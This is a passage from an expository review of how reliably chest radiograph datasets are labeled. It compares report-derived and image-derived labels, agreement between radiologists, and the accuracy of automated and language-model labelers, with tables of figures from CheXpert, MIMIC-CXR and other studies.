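| Finding | Positives if uncertain is negative or dropped | Positives if uncertain is positive | Increase | Studies lost if dropped |
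|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 4,576 | 20,234 | 4.4 times | 8.3% |
| Consolidation | 12,730 | 36,706 | 2.9 times | 12.8% |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | 9,020 | 19,168 | 2.1 times | 5.4% |
| Atelectasis | 29,333 | 58,710 | 2.0 times | 15.7% |
| Pleural other | 2,441 | 4,212 | 1.7 times | 0.9% |
| Cardiomegaly | 23,002 | 29,599 | 1.3 times | 3.5% |
| Edema | 48,905 | 60,476 | 1.2 times | 6.2% |
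| Lung lesion | 6,856 | 7,927 | 1.2 times | 0.6% |
| Pneumothorax | 17,313 | 19,976 | 1.2 times | 1.4% |
| Pleural effusion | 75,696 | 85,115 | 1.1 times | 5.0% |
| Fracture | 7,270 | 7,754 | 1.1 times | 0.3% |
| Lung opacity | 92,669 | 97,010 | 1.05 times | 2.3% |
| Support devices | 105,831 | 106,729 | 1.01 times | 0.5% |

In MIMIC-CXR, counting uncertain labels as positive roughly doubles the number of pneumonia positives. Users of ChestX-ray14 can't choose how to count uncertain mentions, because NegBio discards them along with negated ones.

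Irvin and colleagues trained a model under each policy and scored it on 200 studies against the majority vote of three radiologists who read the images. For atelectasis, counting uncertain as positive gave an AUROC of 0.858, and counting it as negative gave 0.811. For consolidation, counting uncertain as negative did better, at 0.932 against 0.899. Perhaps a radiologist who writes "likely atelectasis" is usually right, while one who writes that consolidation cannot be excluded is mostly being careful. With only 200 studies, the confidence intervals overlap, so this is weak evidence at best. They also tried treating uncertain as a third class, and replacing the uncertain labels with a partly trained model's own predictions. No policy was best for all five findings they tested.

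### Boston and the Veterans Affairs hospitals

Chandrashekar and colleagues compared the CheXpert labeler with CheXbert on MIMIC-CXR and on 91,020 outpatient studies from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) in Boston.

| Finding | Disagreement, MIMIC-CXR | Disagreement, VA | VA positives, CheXpert labeler | VA positives, CheXbert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 44.2% | 5.2% | 28,770 | 29,689 |
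| Pneumothorax | 44.1% | 3.1% | 8,973 | 7,845 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | 42.1% | 15.7% | 33,970 | 7,466 |
| Cardiomegaly | 39.1% | 13.7% | 31,461 | 21,151 |
| No Finding | 25.0% | 4.1% | 34,771 | 32,883 |
| Pneumonia | 17.7% | 3.4% | 11,533 | 6,306 |
| Lung opacity | 13.6% | 21.7% | 54,872 | 41,965 |
| Atelectasis | 10.1% | 0.7% | 21,329 | 21,169 |

Misread sentences probably account for less of the 39.1% disagreement on cardiomegaly than Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest when they take it as a sign of the limits of automated labeling. Disagreement in MIMIC-CXR is highest for effusion and pneumothorax, the two findings whose mentions the CheXpert labeler recognizes best. Johnson and colleagues' counts suggest that most of the cardiomegaly disagreements involve blank labels. The CheXpert labeler gave a positive, negative or uncertain label for cardiomegaly to at most about 67,000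 MIMIC-CXR studies, and CheXbert agreed on 55,531 of them. That leaves about 11,000 studies on which the two could have given conflicting labels, but Chandrashekar and colleagues count 88,995 disagreements. In at least 87% of these, CheXbert must have given a label where the CheXpert labeler left a blank.

The most likely reason is that CheXbert processed whole reports, while the CheXpert labels came mostly from impressions. Radiologists often note a normal heart size in the findings section and do not repeat it in the impression. Benchmarks usually treat a blank and a negative as the same, so most of these disagreements may do little harm.

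The VA columns are a better guide to label errors caused by wording. CheXbert and the CheXpert labeler found nearly the same number of cases of effusion and atelectasis, but the CheXpert labeler found almost twice as many cases of pneumonia and more than four times as many of enlarged cardiomediastinum. CheXbert is probably more accurate, since its positive labels more often had a matching diagnosis in the patient's record within a week of the radiograph.

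### How far do human readers of reports agree?

A labeler cannot score much higher against one person's labels than another person would. Smit and colleagues scored one radiologist's report labels against another's and got an average F1 of 0.805. CheXbert came close at 0.798, and the CheXpert labeler scored 0.743.

Radiologists' agreement on labels depends heavily on the finding. Two radiologists who labeled 650 reports for Fytas and colleagues in Cambridge had a kappa of 0.94 for consolidation and at least 0.80 for atelectasis, lung opacity and pleural effusion. They agreed less on pneumonia, which one marked positive in a single report and the other in 11. They differed mainly on whether a report mentioned pneumonia, since one gave it a label of any kind in 3 reports and the other in 27. Perhaps one counted only the word "pneumonia" while the other also counted "infection".

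In *Extraction of clinical data on major pulmonary diseases from unstructured radiologic reports* (Park, Huh and colleagues, 2024), three lung specialists labeled 900 radiograph reports from three Korean hospitals. Agreement between them (kappa) ranged from 0.38 to 0.94, depending on the disease and the hospital. It varied most for pulmonary edema, active tuberculosis and interstitial lung disease (conditions that inflame or scar lung tissue). Some specialists took a nodule with a cavity in the upper lung as a sign of active tuberculosis, while others wanted more evidence. The researchers left out plainly normal reports. Including them would have made agreement look better.

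### Language-model labelers

Large language models can label a report from written instructions, without hand-made rules or thousands of labeled examples. Developers also use them to train smaller programs that a hospital can run itself. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025) describes a labeler of this kind that covers 76 categories. *ChestPheNoT* (2026) presents small models that highlight the words that support each label, which makes errors much easier to check.

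The size of the improvement varies. *From Bench to Bedside* (2025) reports an F1 of 0.998 for "No Finding" with a labeler built on DeepSeek, against 0.139 for an older tool. The older tool's score is far below those Smit and colleagues measured, so the two tests probably used different reports or definitions of normal. *ChestPheNoT* describes MAPLEZ, a labeler that uses a language model hundreds of times larger than CheXbert but reaches a similar F1, although the scoring methods differ. If people agree only at about 0.8, even a labeler that read English perfectly would have trouble scoring much higher.

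Yamagishi (2026), in *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, used GPT-5.4 to recheck 439,812 labels from 24,434 reports of chest CT, a scan that produces cross-sectional images. The model agreed with 96.4% of the existing labels (kappa 0.88), and radiologists then reviewed the roughly 16,000 disagreements. Agreement was lowest for lymphadenopathy, or enlarged lymph nodes. On 100 reports that radiologists had labeled by hand, a majority vote of several language models did better than any single model or the original labels.

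For radiographs, Park and colleagues give results by disease for GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed. Its labels matched the specialists' majority vote on 99% of reports for pleural effusion and 90% for pneumonia. It wrongly marked pneumonia positive in 6% of the reports without it. If 7% of a dataset's reports truly described pneumonia, that error rate would make about half of the positive labels false. The real share would probably be smaller, since an ordinary dataset contains many plainly normal reports that are easy to label.

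GPT-4 did worst on edema, finding 71% of the positive reports. At one hospital, GPT-4 and the two other models tested found none. The specialists had counted reports of interstitial opacity, a hazy or net-like pattern in the lung tissue, as edema, and GPT-4 had not. A newer model would not necessarily do better, because the report alone doesn't determine whether that pattern should count as edema. The dataset's developers have to decide that and write it into the instructions.

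## Why do radiologists agree on some findings and not others when they see only the image?

When radiologists read the image directly, with no report or labeler involved, they usually agree about a pacemaker or a large pleural effusion but often disagree about a nodule, mild edema or consolidation. *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and colleagues, 2021) traces these differences to three causes. One reader may overlook a faint sign, both may see it but use different cut-offs for calling it abnormal, or they may agree that a shadow is abnormal but give it different names.

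### Nine radiologists and 1,100 radiographs

Duggan and colleagues collected 1,100 frontal radiographs, one per patient, from five hospitals in India. They used the written reports only to make sure the set contained enough abnormal images. Nine US board-certified radiologists, split into two groups, read the images without any clinical history. Three radiologists from each group read each image, so each image had two independent panels. For edema, the study counted only moderate or worse cases, because earlier data had shown so much disagreement over whether an image showed mild edema or none.

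The measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which is read on the same scale as kappa but copes better with a changing set of readers:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose readers mark a finding on 10% of images. When one reader marks it on an image, a second reader will also mark it about 26% of the time if alpha is 0.18, and about 56% of the time if alpha is 0.51.

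| Finding | Single readers | Panels, majority vote | Panels, any reader | Panels, after discussion | Main source of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 | Missed signs |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 | Cut-off |
| Airspace opacity | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 | Naming |
| Pneumothorax | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 | Majority vote catches only the least ambiguous cases |
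| Edema | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 | Cut-off |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 | All three causes |

In the "any reader" column, a finding is present if at least one of a panel's three readers marked it. For the next column, readers who disagreed exchanged anonymous comments online for up to two rounds. This resolved 88% of disagreements, and a majority vote settled the rest.

Duggan and colleagues inferred the causes from how disagreements arose and ended. They did not isolate each cause experimentally, and they had no CT scans to establish what was there. Comparing different ways of combining votes partly tests these inferences, because the effect on disagreement should depend on its cause.

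### Faint signs

A broken rib can appear as a hairline gap where several bones overlap. If one reader misses it, the others can point it out. In one of the two groups, the readers labeled every disputed fracture "present" after discussion.

This is also why the "any reader" rule works so well for fractures. Suppose each reader has a 50% chance of spotting a particular fracture and never reports one that isn't there. A majority of a three-person panel will spot it half the time, so two panels will agree half the time. At least one of three readers will spot it 87.5% of the time, so two panels using the "any reader" rule will agree 78% of the time.

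The rule fails when readers often mark things that others consider normal. For airspace opacity, it gave an alpha of 0.43, no better than single readers, because the reader most inclined to call an opacity decides for the whole panel.

Nodules are also easy to overlook, and readers agree on them much more when someone tells them what to look for. Wei, Flanders and colleagues (2026), in *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease*, showed 17 chest radiologists 1,000 studies along with labels that language models had extracted from the reports. Kappa for nodules was 0.71, compared with the alpha of 0.18 in the Indian images. The labels probably account for only part of the gap, because the readers were chest specialists and the study compared each of them with a majority vote that included their own.

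Agreement also depends on where a finding is. Rudolph, Fink and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretation of Thoracic Radiography Shows Large Discrepancies*, asked nine doctors in Munich to score each side of the chest separately on 563 emergency radiographs. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. For effusion it was 0.65 on the right and 0.56 on the left, where the heart covers much of the lung. Agreement on pneumonia and nodules was also lower on the left, but by less. Pneumothorax did not follow this pattern, probably because the air usually collects at the top or side of the chest, away from the heart. The doctors' skill cannot explain the difference, since the same doctors read both sides of the same images.

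### Different cut-offs

Heart size varies continuously, but a benchmark label must be yes or no. Radiologists can measure the heart very consistently. In *The Performance of a Deep Learning-Based Automatic Measurement Model*, two thoracic radiologists measured the width of the heart relative to the chest with an intraclass correlation of 0.97, where 1 means identical measurements. Yet single readers in Duggan and colleagues' study reached only 0.51 for cardiomegaly, the label for an enlarged heart.

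This is probably because readers often judge heart size by eye. Suppose one reader calls a heart enlarged when it takes up 48% of the chest's width, and another only when it takes up 52%. They will disagree only on hearts between those sizes, so their agreement depends on how many patients fall in that range. In one case from the study, most of the panel called the heart normal until the dissenting reader measured it and persuaded the others.

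Edema has no comparable measurement. Slightly prominent lung markings could be mild edema or normal variation, and an imperfect image can produce a similar appearance. Discussion improved agreement more than either voting rule did, partly because readers withdrew some of their positive calls. In one group, 33 of the 116 images initially positive for edema ended up negative. Even so, an alpha of 0.44 is low for panels of three specialists who have discussed their disagreements.

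Discussion also does little to bring two panels to the same standard. After discussion, one panel still called findings present more often, marking 50 to 66 more images positive than the other for each of airspace opacity, edema and nodule. After discussing one image, the two panels reached opposite conclusions about a possible pneumothorax at the top of the left lung. Agreement on nodules fell slightly, from 0.37 to 0.33. The more lenient panel often chose "hedge" instead of "absent" for nodules, and the study counted a hedge as present.

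The Munich doctors scored their suspicion of each finding from 0 (none) to 4 (certain). They mostly gave pneumothorax a 0 or a 4, but often chose the middle scores for effusion and pneumonia. Moving the cut-off that turns scores into a yes or a no therefore changes more labels for effusion and pneumonia than for pneumothorax.

### Different names for the same shadow

Readers in one of Duggan and colleagues' groups disagreed on whether 51 images showed airspace opacity or edema. After discussion, they settled on opacity for 20, edema for 11, neither for 5, and both for 15, where each side had been partly right.

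Li, Pehrson and colleagues (2022), in *Inter- and Intra-Observer Agreement When Using a Diagnostic Labeling Scheme*, tested more directly how radiologists name what they see. Six radiologists in Copenhagen, two at each of three levels of experience, labeled 100 radiographs without clinical information. Some labels describe what is visible, such as "decreased translucency" (a pale area), and others interpret it, such as "infection". The labels form a hierarchy, so a reader who isn't sure of the specific name can choose a broader one.

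The two least experienced radiologists used the label "decreased translucency" on 51 and 31 images, and "infection" on 0 and 2 images. The two most experienced never used "decreased translucency" and used "infection" on 30 and 13 images. On one image, a novice labeled a finding "decreased translucency", an intermediate reader labeled a similar finding "infiltrate", and an experienced reader labeled it "infection".

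The next table shows how often a second reader also used a label when one reader had used it. Broad labels have an advantage on this measure because readers use them often and so agree on them more by chance. The last two columns, calculated from Li and colleagues' figures, estimate the agreement expected by chance and the agreement beyond chance, the latter on a scale like kappa's.

| Label | Second reader also used it | Expected by chance | Agreement beyond chance |
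|---|---|---|---|
| Decreased translucency, with all narrower labels | 84% | 72% | 0.43 |
| Infiltrate, with all narrower labels | 50% | 31% | 0.28 |
| Infiltrate alone | 34% | 19% | 0.18 |
| Infection | 11% | 9% | 0.02 |
| Atelectasis | 32% | 22% | 0.13 |
| Pleural effusion | 61% | 25% | 0.48 |
| Pneumothorax | 53% | 9% | 0.48 |

Li and colleagues concluded that descriptive labels may improve agreement, and their results support this after correction for chance. The six radiologists agreed moderately on whether part of the lung was too pale, but had almost no agreement beyond chance on whether the cause was infection. The exact values could change with six different radiologists, because the test was small and one reader marked atelectasis on 50 images while the others each marked it on 9 to 25.

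A broad label helps only if radiologists know what it includes. Airspace opacity had the lowest kappa of the 12 labels in Wei and colleagues' study, at 0.48. They defined it as increased density from air spaces filled with fluid, pus, blood or cells. But their instructions to the language model listed atelectasis as an example, even though atelectasis is a collapse of the air spaces. A radiologist who followed the definition would have rejected some of the suggested labels, while one who took the term loosely would have accepted them.

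### How much depends on who votes

In the CheXpert test set, two radiologists with nearly the same doubts about a finding can cast opposite votes. Eight radiologists labeled the set, and five of them voted on the reference standard. *Multi-institution encrypted medical imaging AI validation without data sharing* (2021) lists their four choices as present, uncertain but likely, uncertain but unlikely, and absent. The first two count as positive and the others as negative.

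Abdalla and Fine (2023), in *Hurdles to Artificial Intelligence Deployment*, compared the eight readers with each other and recalculated the majority votes with different panels. *CheXpert chest radiograph test annotations* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and Ko, 2019), a catalog entry for the annotations, gives percent agreement above 90% for pneumothorax and support devices and lists pneumonia and consolidation as the findings with low agreement. The pneumothorax figure is inflated by images that readers agreed were negative, which raise percent agreement for any rare finding.

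There are 56 ways to choose five readers from eight. If six of the eight consider a finding present, all 56 panels will label it positive. If five do, 46 panels will label it positive and 10 negative. If four do, the label depends entirely on who is on the panel, with 28 panels labeling it positive and 28 negative.

*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the votes of the five radiologists who set the reference standard. The counts below are derived from its figures.

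| Finding | Positive images | Positive by 3 votes to 2 | Positive unanimously | One vote short of positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support devices | 261 | 29 | 158 | 21 |
| Lung opacity | 264 | 55 | 142 | 51 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | 253 | 68 | 95 | 95 |
| Pleural effusion | 104 | 35 | 32 | 48 |
| Edema | 78 | 27 | 24 | 49 |
| Atelectasis | 153 | 65 | 32 | 65 |
| Cardiomegaly | 151 | 72 | 6 | 70 |
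| Consolidation | 29 | 22 | 1 | 59 |
| Pneumonia | 11 | 8 | 2 | 16 |

Of the 29 images labeled positive for consolidation, 22 would have been negative if one of the three radiologists who voted yes had voted no. Another 59 images would have been positive if one more radiologist had voted yes. Replacing a single panel member could therefore change a large share of the positive labels for consolidation, but it would change few for support devices.

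The same table shows that much of the disagreement is about what to call a finding. All five radiologists saw a lung opacity on 142 images, but they unanimously labeled consolidation, a kind of lung opacity, on only one. Disagreement about cardiomegaly seems to be more about where to set the cut-off for an enlarged heart. Nearly half of the positive cardiomegaly labels passed by one vote, and almost as many images fell one vote short of a positive label.

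Most images that split the panel 3 to 2 are probably hard for anyone to call, rather than misread by one careless panel member. Elangovan and colleagues compared the panel's majority vote with the readings of the three remaining radiologists. When the panel was unanimous, these radiologists agreed with it 91% to 98% of the time, depending on the finding. When the panel split 3 to 2, they agreed with the majority only 60% to 67% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. If one careless member had caused the close votes, the other radiologists should usually have sided with the majority.

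Some disagreement between benchmarks comes from their choice of categories, before anyone reads an image. Abdalla and Fine also compared the category lists of CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and one commercial product and found little overlap. For example, ChestX-ray14 has a category for infiltration but CheXpert does not, so someone labeling the same shadow for CheXpert would have to choose another category, perhaps consolidation, edema or just lung opacity.

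### Why devices and effusions do well

The three causes of disagreement mostly don't apply to support devices. Metal and many tubes stand out against the lung and have shapes unlike anything in the body. A pacemaker is either there or not, so readers don't have to choose a cut-off. The category also covers every kind of device, so readers can agree on the label without agreeing on which tube they see.

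Pleural effusion has some of the same advantages. A large one has a curved edge that is easy to recognize in a standing patient, and "effusion" is the usual name for it. A small one only blunts the corner between the diaphragm and the chest wall, and old scarring can do the same. In Copenhagen, the two novices labeled a blunted corner on 31 and 21 images, while the two most experienced readers did so on 3 and 0 and used "pleural effusion" more often. Readers therefore agree on effusion more than on pneumonia or consolidation, but a third of the positive effusion labels in CheXpert still passed by a single vote.

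### The order changes with the patients

These rankings don't hold everywhere. In *Deep learning, computer-aided radiography reading for tuberculosis* (Nash, Kadavigere and colleagues, 2020), two radiologists at an Indian hospital read 60 radiographs, half from patients with confirmed tuberculosis.

| Finding | Kappa | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fibrosis | 0.82 | 0.67 to 0.97 |
| Cavity | 0.79 | 0.62 to 0.97 |
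| Cardiomegaly | 0.74 | 0.46 to 1.03 |
| Blunted corner | 0.56 | 0.34 to 0.78 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.52 | 0.27 to 0.78 |
| Any opacity | 0.48 | 0.21 to 0.76 |
| Enlarged lymph nodes | 0.38 | 0.06 to 0.69 |
| Consolidation | 0.31 | 0.08 to 0.54 |

Radiologists here agreed most on fibrosis, or scarring, and much less on effusion. In Copenhagen, radiologists agreed more on effusion than on fibrosis, with agreement beyond chance of about 0.48 and 0.27. Tuberculosis can leave heavy scars that are hard to miss, and radiologists who see many such patients know the pattern well. Scarring of the pleura may also make a blunted corner weaker evidence of fluid. With only 60 images, the intervals for fibrosis and effusion overlap, so the reversal could partly be due to chance.

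Agreement on consolidation from images alone was again among the lowest. The two Cambridge radiologists who labeled written reports agreed on it almost perfectly, so readers have trouble deciding whether a particular image shows consolidation rather than with the term.

Agreement on radiographs of children with suspected tuberculosis also varies by population. *Diagnostic performance of chest radiography for pediatric tuberculosis* reports agreement on cavities of 0.00 in a group from places where the disease is common and 0.53 in a group from places where it is rare. For simple effusions, agreement was 0.59 and 0.80, respectively. Benchmark developers therefore can't assume that a finding labeled reliably at one hospital will be labeled reliably at another.

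### What training can and cannot change

Radiology training reduces missed findings. In Munich, the radiology residents and the residents from other specialties both had about three years of experience, but the non-radiologists took more than twice as long and agreed less with each other. When at least one board-certified radiologist suspected a pneumothorax, all three non-radiologists sometimes saw no sign of one, in up to about half of cases, compared with roughly 20% to 30% for the radiology residents.

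Beyond that level, more experience doesn't seem to produce more agreement. For nearly every finding, the Munich radiology residents agreed with each other slightly more than the board-certified radiologists did. In Copenhagen, experience had made the two most experienced readers more willing to name a cause, but it had not brought them into agreement on which images showed infection. One marked 30 images as infection and the other marked 13. They had about three images in common, and chance alone would have produced about four.

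Radiologists aren't fully consistent with themselves either. Li and colleagues had the same six radiologists label the images again at least three weeks later. For infiltrate and its narrower labels, the least consistent reader gave the same answer both times on about 63% of images.

Written rules can help readers use the same cut-offs and names. A dataset's developers can tell readers to measure the heart, state how much edema counts and explain whether opacity includes atelectasis. Even very experienced readers need such instructions. *Prevention is better than cure* (2023) describes a dataset whose annotators all had at least eight years of experience, yet some drew one box around several abnormalities while others marked each one separately. Such rules make labels more consistent, but some hearts will still be borderline.

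The remaining disagreement comes from the image. The heart can hide a nodule completely, and fluid from heart failure can look the same as pus from an infection. A panel that discusses such a case may reach a consensus, but its members still have only the image. For nodules and the different kinds of opacity, Duggan and colleagues suggest that readers may need another imaging test.

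## Do labels from the report and labels from the image describe the same thing?

Labels from the report and labels from the image only partly describe the same thing. They often differ even when radiologists produce both, so mistakes by labeling programs can't be the whole explanation. The radiologist who writes a report knows things that the image doesn't show and leaves out some of what is visible. This affects labels for pleural effusion less than those for consolidation, atelectasis and heart size.

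### What the reporting radiologist knows

The report on the lymphoma patient, which Rafferty and Rajan print in full, illustrates how much information a reporting radiologist has. The requesting doctor mentioned Hodgkin's lymphoma and a new fever, and asked about pneumonia. The radiologist also had earlier radiographs and both frontal and side views. In the findings section, the radiologist described bulky outlines in the middle of the chest, unchanged since the earlier images and compatible with the known lymphoma. The impression is a single sentence that answers the question about pneumonia.

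Someone looking only at the frontal image would see the bulky outlines but couldn't tell whether they were new or what had caused them, while someone labeling only the report's impression wouldn't know they existed. Even though both would be labeling correctly, the image reader would probably mark enlarged cardiomediastinum as positive, and the report reader would leave it blank, which most benchmarks convert to a negative.

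Earlier images matter most for findings that come and go. Jain and colleagues describe a report that mentions "decreased pulmonary edema" in a patient whose image looked negative for edema when viewed alone. A radiologist who has the earlier image can recognize a little remaining fluid that would otherwise look normal.

The patient's history matters most for findings that look alike. The senior radiologist who settled disagreements for Fytas and colleagues noted that reporting radiologists use the history to tell infection, edema and bleeding apart. Without it, readers may label the same shadow differently. History can also mislead, since a radiologist who expects pneumonia may be more likely to see it.

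### What reports leave out

Radiologists write for the doctor who ordered the image, and that doctor rarely needs a list of everything visible. Radiologists also differ in how much they list. *Reporting Practice Matters* (2026) gives a long and a short version of one report. The long version rules out a nodule or mass, and the short one doesn't mention either. A labeler would mark lung lesion negative for the long version and blank for the short one.

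In *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports*, Olatunji, Yao and colleagues (2019) measured how much information is lost when labels come from reports instead of images. One group of radiologists labeled 1,000 chest radiograph studies from the images, and another group labeled the same studies from the reports.

| Finding | Positive on the image | Positive in the report | Report positives confirmed on the image | Image positives found in the report |
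|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign body or device | 186 | 81 | 98% | 43% |
| Any abnormality | 728 | 683 | 72% | 67% |
| Consolidation | 143 | 257 | 36% | 63% |
| Cardiomegaly | 121 | 37 | 35% | 11% |

Devices are the clearest case of omission. The reports left out more than half of them, although a device that a radiologist did mention was almost always there. Olatunji and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to findings that call for no action, such as tubes already in place, findings unchanged since the last image, and spinal wear in elderly patients.

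Image and report labels for "any abnormality" agreed no more often than chance would predict. They agreed on 489 abnormal studies and 78 normal ones, or 56.7% of the total. Because both sets of labels marked most studies as abnormal, random labeling at the same rates would have produced 58.3% agreement, so kappa is about −0.04. The low agreement is partly because the set was deliberately difficult. For brain MRI, by contrast, *Labelling imaging datasets on the basis of neuroradiology reports* (2020) describes report-derived labels of normal or abnormal as very accurate.

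### Five hundred CheXpert studies

Jain and colleagues covered more findings and used a public benchmark, the CheXpert test set. One radiologist labeled the report impressions for its 500 studies without seeing the images, and the researchers compared these labels with the majority vote of the five-radiologist panel that labeled the images. The kappa ranges again reflect the two ways of counting uncertain report labels. The last two columns count uncertain labels as agreement.

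| Finding | Kappa | Positive on the image only | Positive in the report only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support devices | 0.74 | 53 | 13 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.51 to 0.61 | 11 | 65 |
| Edema | 0.34 to 0.49 | 26 | 49 |
| Lung opacity | 0.40 to 0.41 | 100 | 50 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.29 to 0.34 | 101 | 15 |
| No Finding | 0.29 | 38 | 40 |
| Atelectasis | −0.01 to 0.46 | 75 | 31 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | −0.05 to 0.10 | 223 | 5 |

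When the report and image labels disagreed, effusion and edema were more often positive only in the report, while an enlarged heart, lung opacity and atelectasis were more often positive only on the image.

Another radiologist reviewed the disagreements using the image, the full report and both sets of labels, and gave four reasons for them. The reporting radiologist knew the patient's history and had earlier images, which helps explain the extra effusions and edema. The report labels also came only from the impression section. Some disagreements were ordinary noise, such as a borderline effusion or one the reporting radiologist had overlooked.

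The remaining reason is that the labelers followed different instructions. The person labeling reports marked only the most specific category and left its parents blank, while the image readers judged every category separately. Jain and colleagues think this caused the 223 disagreements on enlarged cardiomediastinum, but it can explain at most 65 of them, because the rule applied to that category only when the report was positive for its child, cardiomegaly. Many of the other 158 or more probably come from reports that didn't mention the heart.

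### Cardiomegaly in the CheXpert reports

The full counts for cardiomegaly follow from the same figures.

| | Image: enlarged heart | Image: no enlarged heart | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report label positive | 50 | 15 | 65 |
| Report label negative or blank | 101 | 334 | 435 |
| Total | 151 | 349 | 500 |

The positive labels are fairly trustworthy, since the panel confirmed 50 of the 65 (77%). The negative labels carry little information. The panel saw an enlarged heart in 101 of the 435 studies labeled negative (23%), compared with 30% of all the studies.

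Report labels for pleural effusion show the opposite pattern from those for enlarged hearts. The panel confirmed only 59% of the positive labels for pleural effusion, but 3% of the negative ones were wrong. For enlarged hearts, a researcher could use the positive report labels to find clean examples but should not rely on the negative ones to find normal hearts.

Jain and colleagues attribute the omission of enlarged hearts from reports mainly to how radiologists report on patients in intensive care. These patients have repeated radiographs, and their doctors usually already know about the enlarged heart, so a radiologist may mention it only if something important has changed, such as fluid collecting around it. In one of the paper's examples, the impression covers only a faint opacity at the base of the left lung. In another, the radiologist noted the enlarged heart in the findings section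 but not in the impression.

Some of the 101 hearts may not have been clearly enlarged. Bedside images exaggerate heart size, and 72 of the panel's 151 positive labels passed by three votes to two, according to Elangovan and colleagues' vote counts. Even if all 72 were among the 101, the report labels would still have missed 29 hearts that at least four of the five radiologists considered enlarged.

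The number of wrong negative labels also depends on how common the finding is. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) compared another sample of CheXpert reports with radiologists' readings of the images.

| Finding | Cases the report left out | Reports without a mention that hid a case |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 14 of 32 (44%) | 14 of 195 (7%) |
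| Atelectasis | 21 of 55 (38%) | 21 of 213 (10%) |
| Pleural effusion | 16 of 142 (11%) | 16 of 81 (20%) |

Radiologists rarely left out an effusion, but effusions were so common in this sample that a fifth of the reports that didn't mention one were for images that showed one.

Kobayashi and colleagues propose treating a finding that the report doesn't mention as unknown instead of negative. When training a model to write reports, they use an estimate of how common the finding is to remove, on average, the penalty for reporting a finding that is present but missing from the radiologist's report. Their method assumes that every finding a radiologist mentions is present. This is reasonable for support devices but doubtful for effusion, where the CheXpert panel rejected 65 of 158 positive report labels.

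The reliability of positive cardiomegaly labels varies between datasets. Olatunji and colleagues' image readers confirmed only about 13 of 37. They tended to ignore borderline hearts, while the reporting radiologists preferred to mention them with a caveat. The 77% figure from CheXpert therefore depends on how readily the panel called a heart enlarged, as well as on the quality of the reports.

### Cambridge and Boston

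Fytas and colleagues compared the two sources directly in their 2026 study. The two Cambridge consultants who labeled the 650 reports also labeled the matching frontal radiographs, without seeing any patient history, and a senior radiologist settled their disagreements over the images. Because the same consultants labeled both sources and no program was used, neither a change of readers nor automated labeling errors can explain the differences.

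| Finding | Kappa between image readers | Kappa between report readers | Kappa between image and report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.54 to 0.56 |
| Lung opacity | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.40 to 0.43 |
| Atelectasis | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.23 to 0.25 |
| Consolidation | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.22 to 0.24 |

Consolidation provides the best evidence that report labels and image labels describe different things. The two consultants agreed almost perfectly about which reports described it and moderately about which images showed it, but the report labels and image labels agreed with each other much less than the consultants did on either task. Of the 148 cases labelled positive from the report, 93 were not labelled positive from the image. Reporting radiologists seem to have used the patient's history to call a shadow consolidation where image readers saw only an opacity. One way to test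 this would be to merge the consolidation and opacity labels and see whether agreement improves.

The evidence is weaker for lung opacity and atelectasis. Image and report labels agreed about as well as the two image readers agreed with each other, so differences between the readers could explain much of the disagreement between image and report labels.

The atelectasis result also depends heavily on one consultant's labels. Fytas and colleagues report that 123 of the 165 images labeled positive, or 75%, were not positive in the reports. But the final image labels have the same totals as one consultant's labels, with 165 positive, 37 uncertain and 448 negative. A small neural network given only the two consultants' labels also reproduced all the final ones. The senior radiologist apparently sided with the same consultant every time. The other consultant marked 44 images positive, fewer than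 either count of positive reports (58 and 68). If that consultant's labels had been the reference, the reports would have seemed to contain too much atelectasis instead of too little.

Agreement was even lower in the comparison on 735 studies from MIMIC-CXR. Two radiologists read the images, and the final label was positive if either marked the finding. The same radiologists labeled the findings section and the impression of each report separately.

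| Finding | Findings section and impression | Image and findings section | Image and impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Lung opacity | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Atelectasis | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For pleural effusion, the findings section agreed better with the image than with the impression of the same report. The findings section describes what is visible, and the impression interprets it. For cardiomegaly, the findings sections gave 188 positive labels and the impressions gave 101. For pneumonia, which is an interpretation, the findings sections gave 36 and the impressions gave 54. Some of the disagreement may also come from reports with only one section, because a missing section leaves every finding blank.

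Cardiomegaly was far more common in these reports than in the image labels, where the two readers marked only 27 and 9 cases. This is the reverse of the CheXpert result, so reports do not always underreport large hearts. Many of the images may have been taken at the bedside, and the readers, who worked in Cambridge, may have been reluctant to judge heart size on them.

### Which model comes first

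Fytas and colleagues next scored 34 versions of image models on the Cambridge studies, once against the image labels and once against each consultant's report labels. They compared the resulting rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Finding | Correlation between rankings | Best model against image labels | Its place against report labels |
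|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | about 0.96 | Three tied at 0.93 | All in the top four |
| Consolidation | 0.88 to 0.89 | JFH | 13th |
| Atelectasis | 0.80 to 0.87 | MRM | 4th |
| Lung opacity | 0.80 to 0.81 | MRM | 1st |

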